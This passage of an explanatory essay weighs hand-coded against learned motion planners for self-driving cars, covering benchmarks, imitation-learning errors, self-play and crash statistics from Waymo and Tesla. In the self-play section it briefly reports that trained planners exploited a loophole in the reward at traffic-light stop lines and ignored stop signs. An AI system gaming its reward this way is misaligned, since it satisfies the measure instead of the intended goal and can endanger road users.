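Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. If the braking values in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the lead car stops. But the rear car takes half a second to respond, and would hit the lead car while both were still moving. Their corrected formula gives a distance of about 1.9 metres. The original proof is sound for the case it assumes, but using the formula outside that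 case would give a wrong answer.

Hasuo lists further limits. Each kind of scene needs its own rule and proof, the number of scenes is huge, and nobody has a complete set of rules. A perception error puts wrong numbers into a correct formula. The theorems cover only safety, so a car can satisfy them while braking uncomfortably or making little progress.

The theorem is about a rule for driving and doesn't establish whether any particular planner obeys it, which is its most important limit when choosing between hand-coded and learned planners. Hasuo considers it hard to prove that a full driving system, which combines numerical optimisation with machine learning, obeys the rule. Even for Baidu's hand-coded planner, a path's low total cost doesn't prove that the path keeps a safe distance. RSS also doesn't restrict how engineers build the planner, so a separate piece of code could apply the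 same rule to a learned one. The proof is therefore a good reason to have some hand-written code in the car, but not much of a reason to write the whole planner by hand.

### Tracing a decision to a line of code

A better reason is that engineers can trace the planner's decisions. If the car in the earlier example passes a van too closely, an engineer can replay the recording, print the three parts of each cost and see that the penalty for leaving the centre of the lane outweighed the one for low clearance. The engineer can then change the weighting, and a colleague can review the change before it goes into any car. Retraining a learned planner, by contrast, can change how it behaves in scenes that nobody meant to affect.

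In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) classified 1,331 repairs to two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of the repairs, the largest share of any category. Some repairs were tiny. One replaced a single line in code that was supposed to discard out-of-date signals from perception but discarded a different set of signals.

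However, Chen and colleagues collected only repairs that changed a single file, because these are easier to classify. This excludes faults that engineers could fix only by changing several files. Their figures show that many faults have a small, local repair, but not what share of all faults these are.

Finding the right line can also take a lot of work. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues studied failures of Volvo Autonomous Solutions' driverless mining trucks in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026). The company has to trace every failure to its cause to keep its safety case valid. An investigation often starts with a brief report that a truck stopped unexpectedly, a timestamp that may be off by several minutes, and several gigabytes of recordings. A fault that shows up in the driving software may have started with a sensor, a delayed message or a wrong setting.

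The researchers gave a team of AI agents 12 past incidents for which the repair was already known. The agents' three best explanations pointed to the faulty file in 10 of them. Two human experts, who could compare the explanations with the actual repair, judged whether any were correct. One accepted at least one explanation in only 4 cases, and the other in 9. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it suggests that even when code is readable, people can know which file to change and still disagree about why the truck failed.

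### Where hand-written rules fall short

Rules that make sense separately can conflict. *Txt2Sce* (2025), a paper on generating test scenes from written reports, describes a fault that appeared when Autoware started in the opposite lane. One module planned the overall route and another the detailed path. When the route needed several lane changes, the first module split it into several paths whose ID numbers no longer matched between the two modules, so the car failed to start. The researchers found the cause by reading the source code, but they needed a test with an unusual starting position to discover the fault. Waymo's school bus recall may be an example of interacting rules on public roads.

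The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Junior's 13 states allow up to 156 transitions between them, and each must be right. RSS is designed to avoid conflicts by having the car work out its required response to each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that one more rule could break this. If they had also required a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, a car with a fast one behind and a braking one ahead would have to accelerate and brake at once.

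A rule about solid lines has a source in law, but nobody can look up the right weights, such as how many seconds of delay are worth 10 centimetres of clearance. Engineers find these values by trial and error, as the Boss team did. As in the van example, a change meant for one behaviour can alter another, so a reviewer who understands the edited line may still not foresee what the car will do. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Bagnell's account links to Aurora, can set such weights from examples of good driving.

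A hand-coded planner can also encounter scenes for which nobody wrote a rule. Of the repairs that Chen and colleagues studied, 147 added a condition for a special case, in planning or elsewhere in the software. Each added condition handles a case that somebody has already come across, and is one more that the next engineer has to take into account.

Fan and colleagues had the same experience at Baidu. They agree that a planner with many rules is easy to understand and explain, but report that theirs got trapped in unusual situations during daily testing. When several obstacles blocked the road, the earlier software decided how to treat each one, and often no trajectory satisfied all those decisions. Stricter rules made the car safer but less able to get anywhere. For example, a rule that cancels a lane change whenever there is a vehicle behind in the next lane would cancel nearly every lane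 change in heavy traffic. Baidu responded in 2018 by writing fewer rules and leaving more to the cost function, which made the planner more capable but gave its engineers fewer explicit decisions to inspect.

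## Did learned planners drive worse than hand-coded ones?

Hand-written rules sometimes got Baidu's cars stuck, but in most experiments published up to 2023, learned planners drove worse than hand-coded ones. Nearly all of those experiments tested imitation learning, however, and a planner trained in another way has since beaten hand-coded ones in simulation.

### How small errors add up

In imitation learning, one small error can lead to larger ones. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how fast the errors can grow, building on an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell.

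Suppose the planner has a probability ε of choosing differently from the human expert at each step, measured on the expert's own recordings. If a mistake didn't affect later steps, the planner would make εT mistakes on average over T steps. Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second is 100 steps, so with ε = 0.001 the planner would average 0.1 mistakes per run, or one in every ten runs.

But after one mistake the car may be in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where ε no longer measures how often the planner goes wrong. In the worst case, the planner gets every remaining step wrong. The chance of a first mistake during the run is at most 0.1, and that mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as 0.1 × 100 = 10. In general the limit is εT², which quadruples when the run is twice as long, whereas εT only doubles.

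Ten mistakes is an upper limit, but the true number can come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same values, the exact formula for this case gives about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times the simple estimate.

They also found a way to bring the growth back to roughly εT. In their method, DAgger, the learner drives while the expert gives the right action for each situation that comes up. Those answers join the training data and the process repeats, so the learner trains on the situations its own mistakes create. DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but using it on a public road would mean letting a half-trained planner make mistakes in traffic.

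### ChauffeurNet

Waymo's researchers looked for a safer way to get the same benefit. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, or either 26 or 30 million examples (the paper gives both figures). The network replaced only the planner. Waymo's perception software supplied a simplified overhead view of the scene, with other road users drawn as boxes, and the network produced a trajectory for the control software to follow.

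A version that only copied the experts could stay in its lane and stop at red lights and stop signs. It did much worse in harder scenes, each simulated in 20 variations. In the scene with a parked car, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. When it started off-centre and at an angle to the lane, it never recovered.

The researchers therefore altered some of the recordings. They moved the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and calculated a smooth path back to the original route, much as Pomerleau had done with shifted camera images for ALVINN. Some of these paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, but with these paths the researchers could penalise the network for planning one. For a random half of the training examples, they also stopped rewarding the network for copying the human, so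 that the penalties had more effect.

The final version recovered every time and hit the parked car in only 10% of the tests, some of which started it too fast to get around the parked car. It was still too aggressive in two tests with a slow car ahead, where it tried to pass and clipped the edge of the road. It also drove a real car and handled turns and stop signs.

Even so, Bansal and colleagues described their network as "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches". They gave no scores for Waymo's existing planner, so the size of the gap is unknown. But they had run the network in a real car in place of that planner, so they were well placed to compare the two, and they had little reason to undersell their own work.

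### Copying the wrong cause

A network can match a driver's actions closely and still have learned the wrong reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can score well by braking whenever the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

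The car's own recent movements can mislead a network in the same way. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The network that received past positions predicted recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269), needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence alone, but that network also did worse on the other two measures.

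ChauffeurNet's developers had run into this problem too. Their network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car's past positions showed it was already slowing down, so they hid those positions in half of the training examples. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem" because the network repeats its previous action.

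As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train a network that can work with any subset of the possible causes, then find the right subset by asking an expert or letting the network act. On a real road, letting the network act has the same drawback as DAgger.

### When more data did not help

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether more recordings would solve both problems. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and produced steering and speed commands. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a significant collision.

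| Traffic | Trips completed in the training town | Trips completed in a new town and new weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Moderate | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The "expert" that the network copied was a hand-coded program. It had the exact position of everything in the simulator, and followed rules such as slowing for a pedestrian less than 15 metres ahead and stopping at 5 metres. The network failed on most trips in dense traffic even though it was copying a program with fairly simple rules. Some of those failures may have come from misreading the image rather than bad planning, and the test cannot separate the two.

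The researchers recorded 100 hours of driving, but networks trained on only 10 hours performed best in most conditions. Most of the extra hours showed the same ordinary driving, which strengthened misleading patterns. A car that has stopped at a red light nearly always stays stopped in the next moment, so the network learned that a stationary car should remain stationary. Some cars stopped and never set off again, more often when the network had more training data.

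Chance also had a large effect on how well a learned planner drove. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. A developer could not assume that retraining a good planner would produce another good one.

This experiment doesn't show that hand-written rules drove better, though. One of the systems compared, CAL, used a network to estimate a few facts about the scene and rules to make the decisions. In dense traffic, it also completed 42% of trips in the training town, but only 10% in the new town.

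### How much data a single network needs

Two Mobileye researchers had already argued that nobody could collect enough data for "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network drives the car (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, 2016). To tell whether such a network fails less than once in a billion situations, a developer has to test it in roughly a billion situations, and training it would probably take far more.

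In a modular system, a dangerous failure may require several things to go wrong at once. For example, the camera software and the radar software might both have to miss the same car. Suppose a failure requires three independent faults, each of which occurs once in a million situations. All three would then coincide once in 10¹⁸ situations. The paper's formula implies that about 16 million examples without any of these faults would establish the one-in-a-million rates with 95% confidence. Testing the combined rate directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ examples.

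The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the faults are nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow each one to be only 1.1 times more likely when the others occur. If one hard scene tends to defeat several parts of the system, the benefit shrinks quickly. If each fault made the next a thousand times more likely, all three would coincide a million times as often. The second is that the car almost never fails while every part is working, except through bad luck such as a burst tyre.

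This is a reasonable argument for separate sensors and separate parts, but a weak one for writing the planner by hand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would let engineers hand-code or train each part, whichever works better. The multiplication also does little for planning, because one sensor can make up for another's failure, but if a car has only one planner and it misjudges a gap, that mistake alone can cause a crash.

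*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), a later theory paper on a related question, found a smaller penalty for training without intermediate steps. It studies programs that reach an answer through a series of steps, not driving specifically. The number of training examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the data show only the final answer, and doesn't grow if they show every step. This supports the idea that checking intermediate steps saves data, but doesn't imply that the saving must be exponential.

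### A simple rule wins in 2023

Researchers who built learned planners mostly compared them with other learned planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared them with hand-coded planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The paper's benchmark, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each.

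In closed-loop tests, a planner scores between 0 and 100 for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding collisions. If it causes a crash with another vehicle, it usually scores zero for that scene. The other vehicles react to the planner's car in one version of the test and replay their recorded movements in the other.

| Planner | Type | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Open loop |
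|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-coded | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-coded | 92 | 93 | 42 |

The Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from 2000, beat every learned planner in the closed-loop tests. PDM-Closed improved on it with a method similar to the Boss team's. It generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It then simulates each one for four seconds, with all other road users keeping their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score.

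Dauner and colleagues also entered a version with a learned component in the 2023 nuPlan competition, where it placed first among 25 teams. They included the learned component to raise the open-loop scores, which the competition also counted. It adjusted only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never followed. When the researchers let it adjust the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score in traffic that reacted to the car fell from 92 to 58.

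PDM-Closed had some advantages it wouldn't have on the road. The simulator gave every planner perfect information about the scene. PDM-Closed also chose its trajectory with a formula that closely resembled the test's scoring, and it never had to change lanes. In the version with reacting traffic, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and were unrealistically passive. Replaying the human driver's trajectory scored only 80 in that version, so beyond a certain point a higher score doesn't mean better driving. The low scores of the learned planners are more informative. PDM-Open's small errors, for example, built up until it left the road, as the theory of compounding error predicts.

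### Good scores without looking at the road

The open-loop column in the table ranks the planners almost in reverse. ChauffeurNet's developers had seen the same pattern in 2018. Their version trained only to copy matched recorded driving more closely than the final version did, but the final version drove far better.

Open-loop scores were nevertheless a common way to report progress in learned planning. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. They trained a small network that received no camera images, only the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". Its planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. The averages for two leading camera-based networks, VAD and UniAD, were 0.37 and 0.46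 metres when they also received the car's motion.

This is because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the recordings, so its current speed is a good guide to where it will be in three seconds. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones barely changed its plans, while changing the speed it was given changed them a lot. The cameras did help keep trajectories on the road. The small network's trajectories crossed the road edge in 2.9% of cases, against 1.6% for UniAD, but the standard scores didn't measure that.

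Li and colleagues concluded that the field should be cautious about its record scores. Such results gave a developer with a working hand-coded planner little reason to replace it.

### Adding trial and error

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues, working mainly at Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their network learned to copy human driving from over 160,000 km of recordings in San Francisco. It also practised in simulation, where it lost reward for coming within a metre of another vehicle or too near the edge of the road. They counted a ten-second scene as a failure if the car had a collision or left the road.

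| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Copying, with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Copying and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination of copying and reinforcement learning failed less than half as often as plain copying in the hardest scenes. But it made less progress along the route, and across all scenes it did no better than copying with practice in simulation. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration.

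The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, which made some failures hard to interpret. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined method that the researchers examined, another vehicle had run into the planner's car because the planner's car was no longer where the human driver's had been. Lu and colleagues compared only learned planners, so their results show that learned planning was improving but not whether it had caught up with hand-coded planning.

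### Planners that practise against themselves

Self-play trains a planner without human recordings. Many copies of one planner share a simulated road, and each earns reward for reaching its destination without crashing or breaking traffic rules. As the planner improves, the traffic around it improves too, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new scenes.

In February 2025, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reported that the best driving agents trained by reinforcement learning still performed far below people. It gave human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in the harder conditions of San Francisco. That year, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow, a self-play system, in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play*. According to *SPACeR* (2025), another paper on self-play, Gigaflow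 showed that self-play can produce robust driving at a large enough scale.

The best closed-loop result of 2026 comes from *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the vehicle software company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley. They trained a planner on real maps, adding a different mix of construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalking pedestrians and other hazards for each practice run. Wu and colleagues point out that Gigaflow had practised only on synthetic maps, among copies of itself and stationary obstacles. The new planner learned only by trial and error and had no hand-coded planner to fall back on. It became the first fully learned planner to lead both Val14, where rules had won clearly in 2023, and InterPlan, which tests rarer situations. Like every planner on nuPlan, it received the positions of other road users directly, so errors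 in interpreting camera images could not affect its driving.

Other groups have found self-play hard to get right. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt Gigaflow's ideas for driving in Tartu, Estonia. The planners turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but fell short of Gigaflow's results. They ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to make way, which is a natural result of training alongside copies of the same planner. *SPACeR* describes such differences from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads.

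Learned planners can drive much better when they are trained on more maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the at-fault collision rate in one of the paper's two test settings fell from 42.8% for planners trained on 10 maps to 3.8% for those trained on 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, although adding three hours helped less.

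### Waymo's scaling laws

Scale has also improved the older approach of learning from recordings. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a series of networks at Waymo to predict how the company's car and the road users around it would move. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet used.

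As the researchers increased the computing power used for training, prediction error fell along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase cut the error by about the same proportion. Developers can use this relationship to estimate how much a larger network will improve before they train it. Driving in closed-loop simulation also improved with more computing power.

Better prediction can go with better driving within one planner design, even though the planners that predicted human driving best in the nuPlan results drove poorly. Dauner and colleagues compared planners of different designs in that study, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of one design. Variety in the data probably helps explain why Codevilla and colleagues' networks, unlike Waymo's, often got worse with more data. Their 100 hours came from one small simulated town, while Waymo's recordings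 came from several cities and were filtered for interesting and diverse scenes.

### How much weak performance explains

From about 2016 to 2023, weak performance was a good enough reason not to use a network trained only to copy human drivers as the whole planner. Waymo's researchers judged in 2018 that their network was not yet competitive, and in 2023 simple rules still beat learned planners on the nuPlan benchmark. Earlier years offer little basis for comparison, since networks such as ALVINN only steered. The public evidence from 2023 to 2026 is unclear, because Waymo had a better training method but published no comparison with a hand-coded planner. In 2026 a learned planner beat the best rules in simulation, so a developer who still excludes learned planners needs a reason other than driving performance.

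Even from 2016 to 2023, performance only partly explains why developers kept learned components out of planning. Most of these experiments came after companies had adopted hand-coded planners, so the results could not have caused that choice, though they could justify it. The experiments also tested networks that replaced the planner, so they provide little evidence against using learning for prediction or for scoring candidate plans. PDM-Closed lost six points when Dauner and colleagues removed its crude forecasts of other traffic, so prediction mattered, and Aurora was using learned prediction on the road during those years.

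A developer that wants to remove the human driver also needs to know how often a planner crashes, not just which planner scores higher. Val14's scenes total less than five hours, which is too short to measure this. A planner that crashes a hundred times as often as an ordinary driver could still expect to get through five hours without a crash.

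## Can miles driven show that a planner is safe?

A developer can measure how often a planner crashes by putting it in real cars and counting, but fatal crashes are very rare. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that its death rate was no higher than that.

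### The mileage formula

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. If a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering n miles without a death, then a fleet that does so has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. For any confidence level C, we set e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

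n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. Dividing that by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the distance for a perfect record. The table adds some other cases, worked out from the formulas in *Driving to Safety*.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
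|---|---|
| Death rate below the human rate, with no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, with one death along the way | 435 million |
| Death rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion |
| Its own death rate to within 20%, if that is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion |
| Injury rate below the human rate, with no injuries | 3.9 million |
| Crash rate below the human rate, with no crashes | 1.6 million |

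To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, a developer must observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther.

Software reliability specialists had reached the general result long before. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot show that life-critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls, meets the extremely low failure rates people expect of it. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

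Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a launch. Their figures support this much more strongly for deaths than for injuries, because a fleet can drive the few million miles needed for evidence about injuries in a reasonable time.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that every mile tests the same planner, so on a strict reading the count restarts at zero whenever the developer changes the software. Mileage totals in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) and on Waymo's Safety Impact page imply that Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave one release unchanged for about 18 months to collect 275 million miles.

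After an update, most engineers would still count some of the old evidence, and how much depends on what changed. Suppose an engineer makes a hand-coded planner wait 20 seconds at a blocked junction instead of 15. A reviewer can find every line that uses the number and argue that the rest of the planner behaves as before. That argument can be wrong, as the example of the parked van showed, but the reviewer at least knows which code to check.

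Retraining can change every number in a network, even when engineers want to correct only one behavior, so a reviewer may find no part that stayed the same. Codevilla and colleagues found that even retraining on the same data can change how well a network drives. Engineers can limit the problem by retraining only part of the network. They can also run the old and new versions through the same scenes and study the differences, though this depends on choosing the right scenes.

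Waymo routinely retrains its driving system. It describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained system goes through simulation before release. Yet the crash statistics on its Safety Impact page combine all releases. Waymo says that separating them would give smaller samples and less certain results, and that recent releases account for most of the miles. It also points out that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers.

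Combining releases is a fair way to find out whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it can hide a bad release. If one release had twice Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to a total of about 180.

Even with this flaw, the calculation is useful as a best case. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, one contributor accepts that the assumption of no change is normally wrong. But if the miles are too few to support a safety claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly overoptimistic.

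### The same arithmetic for hand-written code

The formula requires the same 275 million miles without a death whether a planner is hand-coded or learned, so the formula alone is no reason to prefer either kind. The two differ in the other evidence that a developer can combine with the miles. In the same discussion, the contributor asks how much driving can add to what the developer could claim before the driving began.

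Code reviews and component tests can reduce the miles needed to show that a planner is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5, and that it drives 50 million miles without a death. A good planner has a 78% chance of such a record and a bad one has an 8% chance, so the record multiplies the odds that the planner is good by about 9.5. A developer who initially thought good and bad equally likely can now be about 90% confident that the planner is good. One who was already 90% confident because of such reviews and tests can now be about 99% confident. Without them, reaching 99% would take nearly 100 million miles without a death.

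In the 2010s, developers had few autonomous miles to use as evidence of safety. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million by 2015, nearly always with a trained operator ready to take over, and researchers who compared them with human drivers could not draw a conclusion about injuries or deaths. Developers therefore had to rely mostly on what engineers could learn by reading the code, testing its parts and proving things about its rules. This was a sound reason to prefer a hand-coded planner at the time.

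Inspection can justify some initial confidence in a planner, but trusting the inspection too much makes the final confidence too high as well. A learned planner can also start with some evidence from closed-loop tests, separate checks on its inputs, and a hand-written component that rejects dangerous trajectories. The initial advantage from inspection matters less as the miles build up.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

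Waymo's cars passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals come from a standard exact method for rare events and treat the human rate as known.

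| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

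The intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that the benchmark, which Waymo chose, was too high. An independent study is therefore valuable even though it covers fewer miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA. They removed duplicates, events that weren't really crashes, and crashes that happened on private roads or during manual driving, which left 736 incidents. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Only 159 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

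Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time. They had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%), close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so they counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raised Waymo's crash rate.

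The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. The institute's study puts the human rate there at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.7. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. The institute made no such correction and included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 90% below its own benchmark and about 76% below the institute's.

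For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, the institute found a reduction of only 35%. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low figure. Waymo (2025) also states in its data release notes that California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. If so, the institute's crash rate for human drivers in the city is too low, and 35% understates the reduction.

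Critics have raised several other objections to the comparison:

- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers alone.
- Many of the human drivers have older cars with fewer safety features. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, addressed this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.
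- Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the institute's study, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.
- The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) reports, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

The first and last objections limit what the comparison means, but neither is enough to explain a reduction this large. There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of road.

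The planner's share of the credit is less clear. The largest reduction in injury crashes is in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. These include crashes during left turns across traffic, which are hard to plan. But a car also avoids such crashes by seeing in every direction and never running a red light, and Waymo has a separate system that checks each trajectory. Waymo drove around 80% of the miles in 2025 or later, after it had begun to describe a learned model that helped generate driving plans. The record is therefore good evidence for the safety of a whole car that includes a learned planner and checks on it, but it doesn't show how the planner would perform without those checks.

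No similar evidence exists for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes for every company that files reports, but a company with a reassuring mix could still have a very high crash rate.

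### Why the same miles reveal less about deaths

In the institute's study, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. (This counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so it is higher than the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.) At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 involvements over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 74 crashes with non-fatal injuries and Waymo had 14, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

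By June 2026 Waymo's total was just short of the 275 million miles in the original calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test fatal crashes separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that combined category makes a lower death rate likely. But serious injuries far outnumber deaths, so a planner could do well on the combined measure and still have a rare fault that kills people.

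### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla has made equally bold claims with much less data that outsiders can check. In a letter of 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to investigate, relying largely on a Reuters investigation from May (Senator Markey's office, 2026). According to the letter, Tesla's finance chief called a car using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes".

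The senators object to four of Tesla's choices:

- Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own cars, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. The national figures include many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older.
- It counted a crash only if the software was on at the time or had been on in the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds, because a driver may take over just before a crash that the software caused.
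- It relied on data that the cars send automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

All four would make the software look safer than it is, and such a mismatch can have a large effect. If three crashes led to towing for every one that set off an airbag, comparing the software's airbag crashes with human drivers' towing crashes would make a system exactly as safe as the average driver appear to cut crashes by two-thirds.

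The letter makes a good case that Tesla's figures cannot support its claims. It does not show that the software is more dangerous than human drivers, or estimate how much the figures would change if Tesla corrected them. Outsiders can't estimate that change either, because Tesla redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential and NHTSA does not require it to report mileage. The objection about newer cars also applies to Waymo's main comparison, but the insurance study suggests that it makes little difference there.

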